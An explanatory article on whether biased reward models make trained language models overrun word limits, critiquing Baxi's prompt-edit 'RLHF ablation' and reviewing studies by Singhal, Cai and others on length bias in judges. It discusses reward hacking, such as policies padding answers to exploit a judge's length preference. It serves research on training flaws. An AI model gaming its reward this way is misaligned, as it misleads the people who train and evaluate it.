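# How researchers test whether a biased judge makes trained language models break instructions

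## The causal claim and what would have to be shown

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often break plain instructions about the form of an answer. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of inflation in at most 50 words, and the model writes 140. The 50-word limit is a constraint, which is an explicit requirement in the prompt about the answer, such as a length limit, a required format or a forbidden word. Exceeding the limit is an overshoot. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) asked seven models for critiques of 30 to 60 words, and the typical length ranged from about 48 to about 118 words, depending on the model.

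A popular explanation is that a model learns to break instructions in the last part of training, when a separate system scores its answers and an algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever scores well. If the scorer gives higher marks to long, generous answers, training will push the model past its word limits. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) states this about as strongly as anyone has, calling trained-in helpfulness the "dominant" cause of the violations it measured at medium word limits. The explanation is plausible and may well be right for some models, but much of the evidence offered for this causal claim would look the same if the claim were false.

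### How a model comes to face a judge

Chatbots are trained in several stages, which Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model continues the text it is given and has no particular tendency to stop once it has answered a question. For example, when Lambert gave one base model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the day of the week on which 2009 began.

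Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Engineers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, using the same next-token method. The model learns the question-and-answer format and whatever else the examples have in common.

In reinforcement learning terms, the model in training is the policy, seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. A model asked the same question a hundred times will write many different answers, and perhaps thirty of them will break the constraint. That share is the violation rate, and training can change it by degrees. The reference policy is the policy just before training against a judge begins.

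The judge is whatever scores answers during that training. Often it is a reward model, a language model that engineers have fine-tuned on pairs of answers in which a person, or another model, marked the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual recipe. The reward model assigns each answer a number *r*, and training fits those numbers so that they predict which answer won:

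$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Equal scores predict an even chance of winning, and a one-point lead predicts a win about 73% of the time. That single score combines everything the markers cared about, with no separate score for whether the answer kept to the word limit. The other common judge is a general-purpose language model given written grading instructions, sometimes a detailed rubric.

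In reinforcement learning, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, the judge scores each one, and the algorithm raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a widely used algorithm of this kind. Many set-ups also penalize the policy for moving far from the reference policy, which limits how much it can change to raise its score.

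Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without the scoring loop. A judge can still do harm earlier, when it labels the better answer in each pair. For tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, a program can replace the judge.

Real models usually go through more than one of these. The Allen Institute for AI trained *Olmo 3* (2025), an open family of models, with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For one version, the developers also adjusted the lengths of answers in the DPO data to encourage concision, so they evidently thought preference pairs could make a model's answers longer. Because checkpoints from every stage are available, outsiders can look for the stage at which a habit appears. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 of these checkpoints to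 find where answers lose their variety.

### The claim as a counterfactual

The causal claim is that training would have produced fewer violations if the judge had lacked the bias and everything else had stayed the same, including the reference policy, the prompts, the algorithm and the amount of training.

The causal claim is therefore a comparison between two trained models. People easily confuse this with drift, which is the change in how often a trait appears between the reference policy and the trained policy. In an invented example, the reference policy breaks word limits 20% of the time, and after training against a biased judge the figure is 45%, so the drift is 25 points. If a clean run, identical except that the judge lacks the bias, ends at 35%, the bias accounts for 10 points and something else in the training produced the other 15. If the clean run also ended at 45%, the bias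 would account for none of the drift, which would still be 25 points. Drift is far easier to measure because it takes two checkpoints of one model, while measuring the effect of the bias takes a second training run.

The result of one such comparison also may not hold for other models. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the effect of a wrong reward depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm as well as the reward itself. A bias that does damage in one training run could therefore be harmless in another.

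The claim breaks into four links:

1. The judge scores violating answers at least as high as compliant ones.
2. The policy sometimes produces violating answers.
3. Training against the judge raises their share.
4. The rise disappears when experimenters remove the bias.

### What the judge prefers, and what it ignores

The phrase "at least as high" in the opening link covers two faults. Suppose two answers to the inflation prompt are equally accurate and clear, but one has 46 words and the other has 140. A judge that gives the short answer 6 and the long one 8 has an adverse preference, meaning it scores a violating answer above a compliant one of equal quality. The reward gap for a trait is the mean score of answers with the trait minus the mean score of answers without it on the same prompt, so this judge's gap for overshoot is +2. A judge that gives both answers 7 is adherence-blind, meaning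 it puts no weight on whether an answer met the constraint, and its gap is zero. A judge fit for the job might give the short answer 7 and the long one 3.

Training against the judge with the +2 gap rewards the policy for overshooting. Training against the judge that scores both answers 7 gives it no incentive either way, so the violation rate may stay where the reference policy had it or move for some unrelated reason. If the rate stays at 40% when a judge that penalised violations would have brought it down to 10%, the blind judge failed to remove violations but did not create them. People who say that a judge taught a model to ramble generally mean that the judge created the rambling. The repairs differ too. An adverse preference has to be removed from the judge, whereas blindness requires an addition, such as a program that counts words.

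One judge can also have both faults. A judge that adds points for length whatever the prompt asks ignores the limit and still scores the 140-word answer above the 46-word one. Researchers can check for this by deleting the limit from the prompt and having the judge score the same two answers again. If the gap stays at +2, the limit played no part in the score. The same judge would appear to enforce the instruction if the prompt asked for at least 100 words. So an adverse preference depends on both the judge and the constraint, and researchers may learn little from a test on word limits about how the judge treats formats or forbidden words.

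Most of the difficulty is in ensuring that the compared answers are of equal quality. If the limit is 50 words, a judge that prefers a correct 55-word explanation to a wrong 50-word one is not showing a meaningful bias. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) points out that meeting a constraint can conflict with doing the task well. A researcher who compares a judge's average scores for violating and compliant answers, without matching them for quality, may therefore mistake the effect of this conflict for bias.

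Researchers who build tests for judges therefore carefully match the answers being compared. Malik and colleagues put one compliant answer beside three violating ones and checked by hand that compliance had not made the answer worse in other ways. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, took all the answers to a given instruction from a single model to keep style and writing quality roughly constant. They kept a pair only if the better answer met every constraint that the worse one met and at least one more, and their reviewers removed pairs in which the worse answer was better written. For part of its test, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) instead uses a stronger model to write the answer that misses the instruction, so that the wrong answer tends to look better on the surface.

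A scorer can also have the opposite defect. *LIFT* (2026) describes a training reward that gives 1.0 when an answer meets every constraint and 1/256 otherwise, regardless of whether the answer addresses the question. Replacing a biased judge with such a scorer would change two things at once, removing both the bias and any reward for addressing the question.

### Supply, rise and removal

A judge's preference has no effect by itself, because this kind of training redistributes probability among answers that the policy can already write. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) note in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that a trait that no answer shows cannot become more common, however strongly it correlates with reward. Shang and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simplified class of policies. If a faulty reward differs from the correct one only on answers that the starting policy almost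 never writes, training on either reward leads to nearly the same policy. This guarantee weakens quickly, because how rare those answers must be at the start grows exponentially with training time.

Violations also can't become more frequent at the opposite extreme, where the policy already overshoots every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a general version of this point, with a formula that relates drift to the judge's scores and to how much the reference policy varies. The reference policy probably breaks word limits often enough for training to reinforce the violations. It may produce too few examples of stranger habits, such as slipping a particular phrase into every answer.

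To show that violations rise, researchers measure them on the same prompts before and after training, using a program to count them where possible. But violations can rise even if the judge has no preference for them. If correct answers tend to run long and the judge rewards only correctness, overshoot will rise along with correctness. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. A reward gap and a rise, even together, therefore don't establish that a preference for violations caused the rise.

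That puts most of the weight on removal. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Testing the causal claim requires knowing what would happen without the judge's bias. Researchers can't remove the bias from an ordinary judge, because nobody observes true quality directly and because the bias is a mixture of many biases that are hard to separate. They can instead plant a bias, which is a preference they deliberately add to a judge and can later remove. But a planted bias may not resemble the ones that judges pick up by accident.

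Shapira and colleagues describe the evidence that preference training increases sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, as mostly observational. They say it often leaves unclear whether the learned reward, the algorithm or the two together caused the increase. Without some form of removal, the evidence on overshoot has the same limitation.

### What else could explain the violations

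Several other causes could produce a model that writes 140 words when the user wanted 50.

- Pretraining may have left the habit in place, since people writing on the web rarely work to a stated word limit.
- The supervised examples may be long, or may break the constraints in their own prompts, and *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) warns that standard SFT can overfit to a dataset's surface features, verbosity included.
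- The training algorithm may act on length by itself: standard GRPO divides each answer's loss by the answer's length, so, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, a long wrong answer takes a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one.
- The model may be unable to count its words or plan an answer to fit, which is roughly how *SciIF* (2026) reads a blog post that ran far past a 300-word limit.
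- The evaluator at test time may be biased, so that a language model deciding whether answers complied reports violations, or changes in them, that a word counter would not find.

These causes produce different evidence. A habit from pretraining or from supervised examples should already appear in the reference policy. An effect of the algorithm should also appear in the clean run, which uses the same algorithm. A model that cannot count should miss its targets whichever judge trained it, though not necessarily by writing too much. An evaluator's mistakes should disappear when a program does the counting. Several causes can operate at once, and in a commercial model several probably do.

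Researchers have used seven designs to get at the question, and they reach different parts of the chain.

| Design | What the researchers do | Link it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Change the wording of the request to a finished model | Whether the policy can produce both violating and compliant answers; the training links stay untouched |
| Reward substitution | Train on a simple quantity, such as a word count, in place of the judge's score | Whether rewarding a trait is enough to raise its share |
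| Correlation | Measure the judge's reward gap, then compare it with later drift | Whether the judge's preference and the rise go together |
| Planted bias | Add a known preference to the judge and compare with a clean run | Whether the rise disappears without the bias |
| Judge swap | Train the same reference policy against different judges | Whether the rise depends on the judge, though judges differ in more than one respect |
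| Stage comparison | Measure violation rates after pretraining, SFT and each later stage | Whether the rise happens during training against the judge |
| Audit of a deployed model | Trace a known habit back through a product's training records and rewards | All four links for one habit, as far as the records allow |

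## A prompt edit reported as the removal of RLHF

The main evidence for the causal claim in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* is an experiment in which the paper's author, the independent researcher Rahul Baxi, removed some words from a prompt. Almost all of the word-limit violations of nine models then disappeared. Baxi calls the experiment an "RLHF ablation". RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and an ablation removes one component of a system to find out what it does. Removing RLHF would have come close to a comparison with a clean run, but every model had exactly the same training in both halves of the experiment.

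### The task and the dip in the middle

Baxi asked models to explain a concept, such as impressionism, in exactly 35 words. A language model rewrote each prompt at five lengths, from about 2 words to about 135. Baxi tested nine models on eight concepts, making 72 combinations. A panel of three language models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored every answer for constraint compliance and, separately, for accuracy. Baxi used the same panel in a companion study of factual reliability, *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025).

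In 70 of the 72 combinations, compliance followed a U-shape as prompts got longer. Compliance was high with the shortest and longest prompts and lowest at about 27 words.

Baxi explains the dip with a "constraint salience hypothesis", under which a model obeys a limit when the limit stands out against the rest of the prompt and the model's learned habits. Under this hypothesis, a two-word prompt leads to a reply that happens to be short enough. A 135-word prompt states the limit explicitly and more than once. A 27-word prompt gives the model enough material to start explaining but mentions the limit only in passing, so the model follows its trained habit of being helpful and its answer is too long.

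This explanation is reasonable, but the prompts differed in more than length. By Baxi's description, the limit was explicit and repeated in the longest prompts, buried in the medium-length ones and only implied in the shortest. Compliance could therefore have dipped at medium lengths because the limit was harder to notice there. A model trained without RLHF might produce the same curve, but Baxi did not test one.

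### What Baxi deleted

For the ablation, Baxi used only the 27-word prompts and edited the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before the user's message. He deleted words that asked for helpfulness and thoroughness, such as "comprehensive" and "detailed".

The panel's scores rose in 71 of 72 trials, and the remaining trial already had a perfect score. The edited prompt produced perfect compliance in 57 trials. Baxi reports a mean improvement of 598%.

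That percentage makes a large effect look even larger because it averages the percentage gains of the separate trials, so the trials with the lowest starting scores raise it the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the open model gpt-oss-120b went from 0.08 to 1.00, a gain of 1,150%, while OpenAI's o3 went from 0.29 to 1.00, a gain of 245%, although the two gains differ by only 0.21 points. Averaged over the nine models, compliance rose from about 0.18 to about 0.99. Baxi had predicted an improvement of 40 to 50%. The reported improvement was more than ten times that, so it confirms the direction of the prediction but not the magnitude, although Baxi counts it as confirming both.

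Baxi concludes that trained-in helpfulness is the dominant cause of violations at this prompt length, and in most cases the only one. This conclusion has some merit. The word "comprehensive" in a system prompt can only affect a model that has learned to act on it, and models learn much of their obedience to system prompts after pretraining. All nine models moved the same way on all eight concepts, so the effect isn't specific to one company's product. Perhaps the deleted words had triggered a disposition installed by RLHF, and deleting them was an easy substitute for removing the disposition itself.

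Editing the prompt did not remove any disposition that RLHF had given the models. If RLHF had taught them to overrun word limits as a general habit, they should have kept overrunning with the edited prompt, but they complied almost perfectly. Taken at face value, Baxi's figures are therefore evidence against the idea that helpfulness training makes models break word limits by default.

RLHF might still have a narrower effect, making models give too much weight to a request for detail when it conflicts with a limit. The prompt edit can't test for this either, because it doesn't show how a differently trained model would weigh the same two requests. A model that has only been pretrained would probably also write more after the word "comprehensive", since comprehensive explanations on the web tend to be long.

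### Two instructions in competition

A request for a comprehensive, detailed explanation conflicts with a request for 35 words. *Control Illusion* (2025) deliberately creates such conflicts. In one example, the system message calls for at least ten sentences with comprehensive insights, while the user wants a blog post of fewer than five sentences. A model that writes twelve sentences violates the user's limit but follows the developer's instruction.

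Models differ widely in how they settle such conflicts. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as a very brief answer and a comprehensive, detailed one, and used programs to check which constraint each answer met. When the researchers put one constraint in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, the eight models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Inability can't explain that spread, because every model obeyed at least 94% of the time when given a constraint alone.

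Baxi's edit reveals this kind of behaviour. Models weigh competing instructions, so removing one lets them follow the other. Developers who want models to obey users' word limits therefore have reason to be wary of asking for comprehensive answers in the system prompt. But the finding is only loosely related to the common complaint about overshoot, in which a user asks for 50 words, nobody asks for detail, and the model still writes 140.

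Balp-Straffon and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the weighting has a single source. They also ran each conflict with both instructions in the user's message, to see how much the system prompt's special position mattered. Among three models in Google's Gemma 4 family, the position made almost no difference to the smallest and a great deal to the largest, so size may matter as well as training. They then added a fixed vector to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that followed the system prompt least, while it wrote its answers. On a subset of four conflicts, this raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The vector changed the model's behavior without retraining it or removing a stage of its training, so a change in behavior after a prompt edit does not show that the edit removed one.

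Prompt edits unrelated to helpfulness can also change compliance a lot. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models short factual requests with exact targets of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They used no system prompt, changed only the phrasing of the word count, and counted the words with a program. Nine models hit the target 54.9% of the time when told to answer "using exactly N words", but 36.7% of the time when the number came at the end of the sentence ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N"). When told to avoid any number of words other than N, they hit it 33.8% of the time. Under that last wording, the wider set of models gave some answers that were too long and others that were too short, and a trained tendency to say more would not explain the short ones.

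Moving a number to the end of a sentence caused an 18-point drop, so it matters whether the limit was equally clear in both of Baxi's conditions. Even if Baxi left the wording of the limit unchanged, deleting the requests for detail around it would have made it more prominent, which should improve compliance by itself under the constraint salience hypothesis. The edit therefore removed a competing demand and also made the limit stand out more, and the result can't separate the two effects. To separate them, Baxi could have replaced the deleted words with neutral ones of the same length, or left them in and put the limit in capitals. Baxi predicts that writing "EXACTLY 35 WORDS" would improve compliance by 30 to 40%, but leaves the test to future work.

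### Figures that do not fit together

The paper also has internal problems, some of which affect how far a reader can trust the size of the effect.

The most serious problem concerns the scoring. Baxi prints two of GPT-5's answers about impressionism, for which the target was exactly 35 words. GPT-5 wrote 149 words with the original prompt and 24 with the edited one, so by a strict count both answers fail. Baxi calls the 24-word answer near-perfect compliance, although it is nearly a third too short. The panel evidently agreed, because GPT-5's average over all eight concepts after the edit is 1.00, which leaves no room for a low score on any of them. The panel seems to have rewarded brevity more than compliance with the stated length.

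Baxi defends the panel on the grounds that its members agreed with one another. Their agreement on compliance, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But if all three judges accept 24 words as 35, they agree perfectly and are wrong. In the companion study, Baxi describes the panel's role as applying criteria consistently, not establishing objective correctness. Consistency may be the best anyone can do for some qualities of an explanation, but a line of code can count words correctly.

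Zhan and colleagues' results are another reason to doubt the near-perfect scores. Their models met exact targets of 12 words or fewer only about half the time under the plainest wording. The two sets of models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it would be surprising if Baxi's models wrote exactly 35 words almost every time.

The baseline is also unclear. Baxi gives baseline compliance as 6.54 out of 10 in one place, while the baselines in the ablation table run from 0.08 to 0.29. Rescaling doesn't reconcile them, because 0.08 to 0.29 out of 1 is only 0.8 to 2.9 out of 10. One possible explanation is that the ablation's starting prompt contained more insistent requests for detail than the main test's prompts. If so, the ablation removed a problem that its own system prompt had largely created, and the result would be weak evidence about the dip it was supposed to explain.

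The two parts of the paper appear to cover different sets of models. The methods section and the overall summary table both list different models from the ablation table. The summary table includes GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-v3, among others, while the ablation table has Mistral Medium, Phi-4 and Grok 4 Fast. Only GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini appear in both tables. The ablation table has the same nine models as the companion study, so Baxi may have run the ablation on that study's models. The summary table also includes Claude Opus 4.1, which was on the judging panel and so presumably scored its own answers.

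As further evidence about training, Baxi reports that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, beat "efficient" models by 27.5%. If that figure refers to the compliance scores in the summary table, it can't be right, because the best model there (8.32 out of 10) scored only 19% above the worst (6.98). Even a correct figure would compare finished products from different companies, which differ in size and data as well as training method.

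Baxi also makes an arithmetic error. The 149-word answer exceeds the 35-word limit by 326%, not 414% as reported, though this error doesn't affect anything of substance.

Despite these problems, the edit probably had some effect. One answer shrank from 149 words to 24, and it would be surprising if models ignored a request for detail. But we won't know how much the edit changed compliance with "exactly 35 words" until someone counts the words in all the answers.

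### What a real ablation would vary

The difference between changing a prompt and changing the training is easy to write down. Let *V*(θ, *s*) be the violation rate of a model with weights θ (the numbers that training adjusts) under system prompt *s*, with the user's request held fixed. Baxi compared two prompts on one set of weights:

$$V(\theta, s_{\text{detailed}}) - V(\theta, s_{\text{plain}})$$

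The causal claim concerns two sets of weights under one prompt:

$$V(\theta_{\text{helpful}}, s) - V(\theta_{\text{clean}}, s)$$

Here θ_helpful comes from training against a judge that favours thorough answers even when they break a limit, and θ_clean comes from the matching clean run. The first difference can be large while the second is zero, which would happen if both models obeyed requests for detail equally readily.

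An experiment that tested the claim would have four cells, of which Baxi filled the top two.

| | System prompt asks for detail | Request for detail deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the helpfulness preference | Average compliance about 0.18 | Average compliance about 0.99 |
| Trained without it | Not measured | Not measured |

The bottom row would distinguish between explanations that the top row cannot. If the clean model also scored about 0.18 when asked for detail, the helpfulness preference would have nothing to do with the violations. If it scored 0.80, the preference would have made the model far too responsive to requests for detail, and Baxi's conclusion would be largely right. The ordinary complaint about overshoot concerns the right-hand column, which shows what each model does when nobody has asked it to elaborate. Baxi's models have almost no violations there for training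 to explain, at least as the panel scored them.

The two training runs would have to differ only in the judge's preference for thoroughness. Skipping RLHF for the clean model would not work, because RLHF may also teach a model to respect limits, and the comparison would mix that benefit with the harm from the judge's bias. Comparing published checkpoints from before and after a training stage has the same drawback, though it takes much less compute. The experimenters would also have to report overshoot separately from undershoot, so that a model that learned to write 24 words is not counted the same as one that learned to write 35.

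## Answer length: replacing the reward with a word count

Baxi edited the prompt and left the models' training unchanged, whereas Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) changed the training itself in *A Long Way to Go* to find out why reinforcement learning made chatbots' answers longer. Earlier researchers had largely attributed this effect to the training algorithm. Singhal's team changed the data, the judge and the algorithm separately, and concluded that the main source was the judge. However, the models were small and are old by 2026 standards, and the experiments set no length limits.

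### Three judges that favored long answers

Singhal and colleagues trained one judge on each of three datasets. WebGPT contains questions with long-form answers that people had compared. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, with one prompt designed to produce a worse answer (for example, by asking for unhelpful output). The researchers then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which had already been through SFT, against these judges with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older relative of GRPO.

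Answers got longer in all three settings: from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The judges' scores rose too. Scores could have risen because the answers got better or merely because they got longer, so the researchers sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin:

$$\text{gain at fixed length} = \sum_b w_b \left(\bar r_b^{\text{ after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{ before}}\right)$$

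Here *w*<sub>b</sub> is the share of all answers that fall in bin *b*, and each *r̄* is an average score. The rest of the total gain comes from answers moving into longer bins, where scores were already higher. The gain at fixed length was about 2% of the total on WebGPT (0.02 of 0.82), 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks because WebGPT answers grew so much that few length bins held answers from both before and after training. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain not attributed to length rose to 15%. Most of the gain was still attributed to length, but this doesn't establish why longer answers scored higher. They may contain more useful information, and a judge that rewards the information could produce the same figures as a judge that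 rewards the extra words.

### A reward that only counts tokens

The researchers then dispensed with the judge and scored answers on length alone:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The score is 1 when an answer has exactly *L* tokens and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer than that. The researchers set *L* to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, all above the starting average lengths. To compare quality, they had a panel of language models simulate human preferences between the new answers and the SFT model's answers.

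| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens after SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After PPO with the learned judge | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| After PPO with the length formula | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate over SFT, learned judge | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A word-count formula that ignores the meaning of an answer did about as well as a judge trained on thousands of comparisons. This reflects poorly on the learned judges, but it is evidence only that rewarding length in training makes answers longer. Training with the learned judges may have lengthened answers for other reasons.

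In the WebGPT runs, the formula lengthened answers by 18 tokens and the judge by 130, yet the win rates were almost the same. Extra length doesn't explain the formula's win rate. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference policy discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to reach the target with fuller descriptions. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

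### Looking for the source

Singhal and colleagues next changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They tried four changes to the PPO stage: a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy, a penalty on length, rescaled rewards, and a rule that dropped long answers from training. On WebGPT, the changes that worked kept answers to between 120 and 128 tokens instead of 230. But in every successful run, answers were still longer than the SFT model's, and the judge's score rose less than in ordinary PPO. The length penalty and the rule against long answers often stopped the score from rising at all. These changes seem to have slowed reward optimization in general, which also reduced length.

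The judges tended to give longer answers higher scores. Across eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The preference for length was much weaker in the training data, where the longer answer was preferred in only 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs. Singhal and colleagues found that the judges were nearly undecided on most training pairs and that their confident predictions followed length, even when those predictions were wrong. Length was apparently an easy pattern to learn in data that had few others.

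The most informative change was to balance the data by discarding pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, this lowered the correlation to −0.09. The policy trained against the new judge wrote 148 tokens on average, and its answers beat those of the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time.

This is close to a comparison between a biased run and a clean run. The drift under the original judge was 54 tokens, but the two trained policies differed by 109, so drift may understate the judge's effect. The true difference is probably larger still, because generation stopped at 256 tokens and the ordinary policy's answers averaged 257, so almost all of them must have reached the cap.

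Results were less clear in the other two settings, WebGPT and RLCD. On WebGPT, the balanced judge picked the better answer only 53% of the time, and the researchers report no successful PPO run against it. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the judge's correlation with length, and answers still grew to 82 tokens. Another treatment of the RLCD data added good answers taken from other questions and labeled them as bad. This lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but the policy's answers grew to 112 tokens, longer than under the original judge. A judge's correlation with length therefore doesn't reliably predict how long the policy's answers will be.

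As a control, Singhal and colleagues ran a small experiment, reported in the paper's appendix, with a judge trained to prefer harmless answers. Its scores tended to fall with length (a correlation of about −0.3), perhaps because a refusal is both short and harmless. PPO against this judge did not lengthen answers, so whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward, although some other algorithms may have a length effect of their own. DPO, which uses no separate judge, also lengthened answers on the three original datasets, to 164, 248 and 68 tokens.

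For average length, then, the case against the reward model is fairly strong, particularly on Stack.

### Long answers and broken limits

A longer answer doesn't break an instruction unless the prompt limits length. One of the WebGPT questions is why adults don't roll out of bed, and a 230-token answer to it violates no instruction. Training may make a model write longer answers by default without affecting whether it obeys a stated limit.

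The length of a model's answer can depend heavily on whether the prompt sets a word range. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, the seven models typically wrote between 240 and 397 words when the prompt set no range, while the human average was 54. Most of the excess disappeared when the prompt asked for 30 to 60 words, although a 200-token cut-off accounts for part of the drop in the three wordiest models.

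Training with a judge that prefers longer answers could make a model break length limits more often in two ways. It could increase the default answer length of a model that ignores limits, or make a model less likely to obey limits it would otherwise follow. Measuring average answer length on prompts that state no limit can detect only the change in default length.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) measures violations directly, using AlpacaEval-LI, a test that adds a maximum word count to general requests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model broke 65.8% of the limits after ordinary DPO, and its violation rate rose as the limits got tighter. Violations are the right thing to measure, but we can't tell from the rate after training alone whether the training raised it.

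### Judges that take the limit into account

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges respond to stated length limits at all. They presented the paper, *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The researchers first trained ordinary judges on human preference data. The longer answer was the preferred one in about 60% of their test pairs. When the researchers replaced each prompt with a random one, the judges' accuracy stayed around 60% and they chose the same answer as before in more than 85% of cases, so the prompt evidently had little influence on the scores.

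To test length limits, the researchers took two answers with the same meaning but different lengths and set the word limit between their lengths, so that only one complied. The judges picked the compliant answer 49% to 53% of the time, no better than chance.

That looks like adherence-blindness, but it could also hide an adverse preference. Cai and colleagues use two kinds of limit, "or less" and "or more". If their test mixes the two evenly, a judge that always picks the longer answer will pass every "or more" item, fail every "or less" item and score 50%. Scoring the two kinds separately would show which fault the judges have.

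Making a judge's score independent of length does not fix this. Judges built with ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality in the score, picked the compliant answer between 49% and 58% of the time.

An obvious remedy is to add limits to the prompts in the training pairs and mark the compliant answer as the better one. Judges learned this quickly and scored between 84% and 95% on the limits, but they did not reliably improve at judging quality, and some got worse. Cai and colleagues instead keep the answer fixed and vary the prompt. Suppose people preferred a 140-word explanation of inflation. The judge learns to score that answer higher for "Explain inflation" than for the same request with "in 50 words or less" added:

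$$P(x \text{ beats } x_{\text{limit}} \mid y) = \frac{e^{r(x,\,y)}}{e^{r(x,\,y)} + e^{r(x_{\text{limit}},\,y)}}$$

Here *y* is the answer, *x* is the plain prompt and *x*<sub>limit</sub> is the prompt with a limit that the answer breaks. For the answer that people rejected, the researchers instead add a limit that the answer meets, and the judge learns to score the answer higher with the limit than without it. Each comparison involves only one answer, so a general preference for long answers can't determine the result.

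The judge needs to be trained on both halves. A judge trained on only one can learn that any limit lowers the score, or that any limit raises it. Judges trained that way picked the compliant answer only 33% to 46% of the time, compared with 85% to 93% for judges trained on both halves.

### What happened to the policies

Cai and colleagues trained models with DPO to measure how often the trained policies violated length instructions. The table gives the share of answers that broke an "or less" limit. The "instruct" models came with instruction training from their developers, but the "base" models did not, so they gave the base models SFT before DPO.

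| Starting model | Ordinary DPO | DPO with a length penalty | Response-conditioned DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 94.3% | 91.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Base | 86.4% | 72.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 10.4% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 12.3% | 13.0% | 0% |

The large improvement in the last column reflects more than the removal of a bias. Response-conditioned DPO also uses roughly twice as many preference pairs, and the additional pairs teach compliance directly by making an answer less probable when the prompt sets a length limit that the answer breaks.

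Cai and colleagues also ran PPO, where they could change only the judge. With judges built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same starting policy wrote an average of 671 words after training with the ordinary judge, 343 with ODIN and 308 with the response-conditioned judge. They report quality and average length for these runs, which isolate the judge's effect, but not how often responses violated stated length limits.

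All four models were trained with ordinary DPO on the same preference data, yet the Base models broke 86% to 94% of the length limits and the Instruct models broke 10% to 12%. A bias in the data therefore can't by itself explain the difference.

The limits seem to have had almost no effect on the length of the Base models' answers. After ordinary DPO, Qwen Base averaged 517 words with no limit and 544 with an "or less" limit. It met 99.8% of "or more" limits and 5.7% of "or less" limits, as one would expect from a model that writes long answers regardless of the prompt. Qwen Instruct's answers fell from 261 words without a limit to 137 with one. Cai and colleagues don't give violation rates from before DPO, so the Base models may already have been breaking most limits when preference training began.

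DPO with a length penalty should come closer to removing the bias, because it doesn't also teach the model about length limits. It had little effect on violations except in Llama Base. But it also failed to shorten the Base models' answers, so its weak effect there is little evidence of what successfully removing the bias would do.

A low violation rate can also make a fix look better than it is. Cai and colleagues tried the obvious fix in DPO, putting length limits in the prompts and marking the compliant answer as better. Llama Base trained this way met 98.8% of "or less" limits, but its answers averaged fewer than seven words when the average limit was 180. They beat the SFT model's answers on quality in only 0.25% of comparisons.

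### Inferring the cause from the repair

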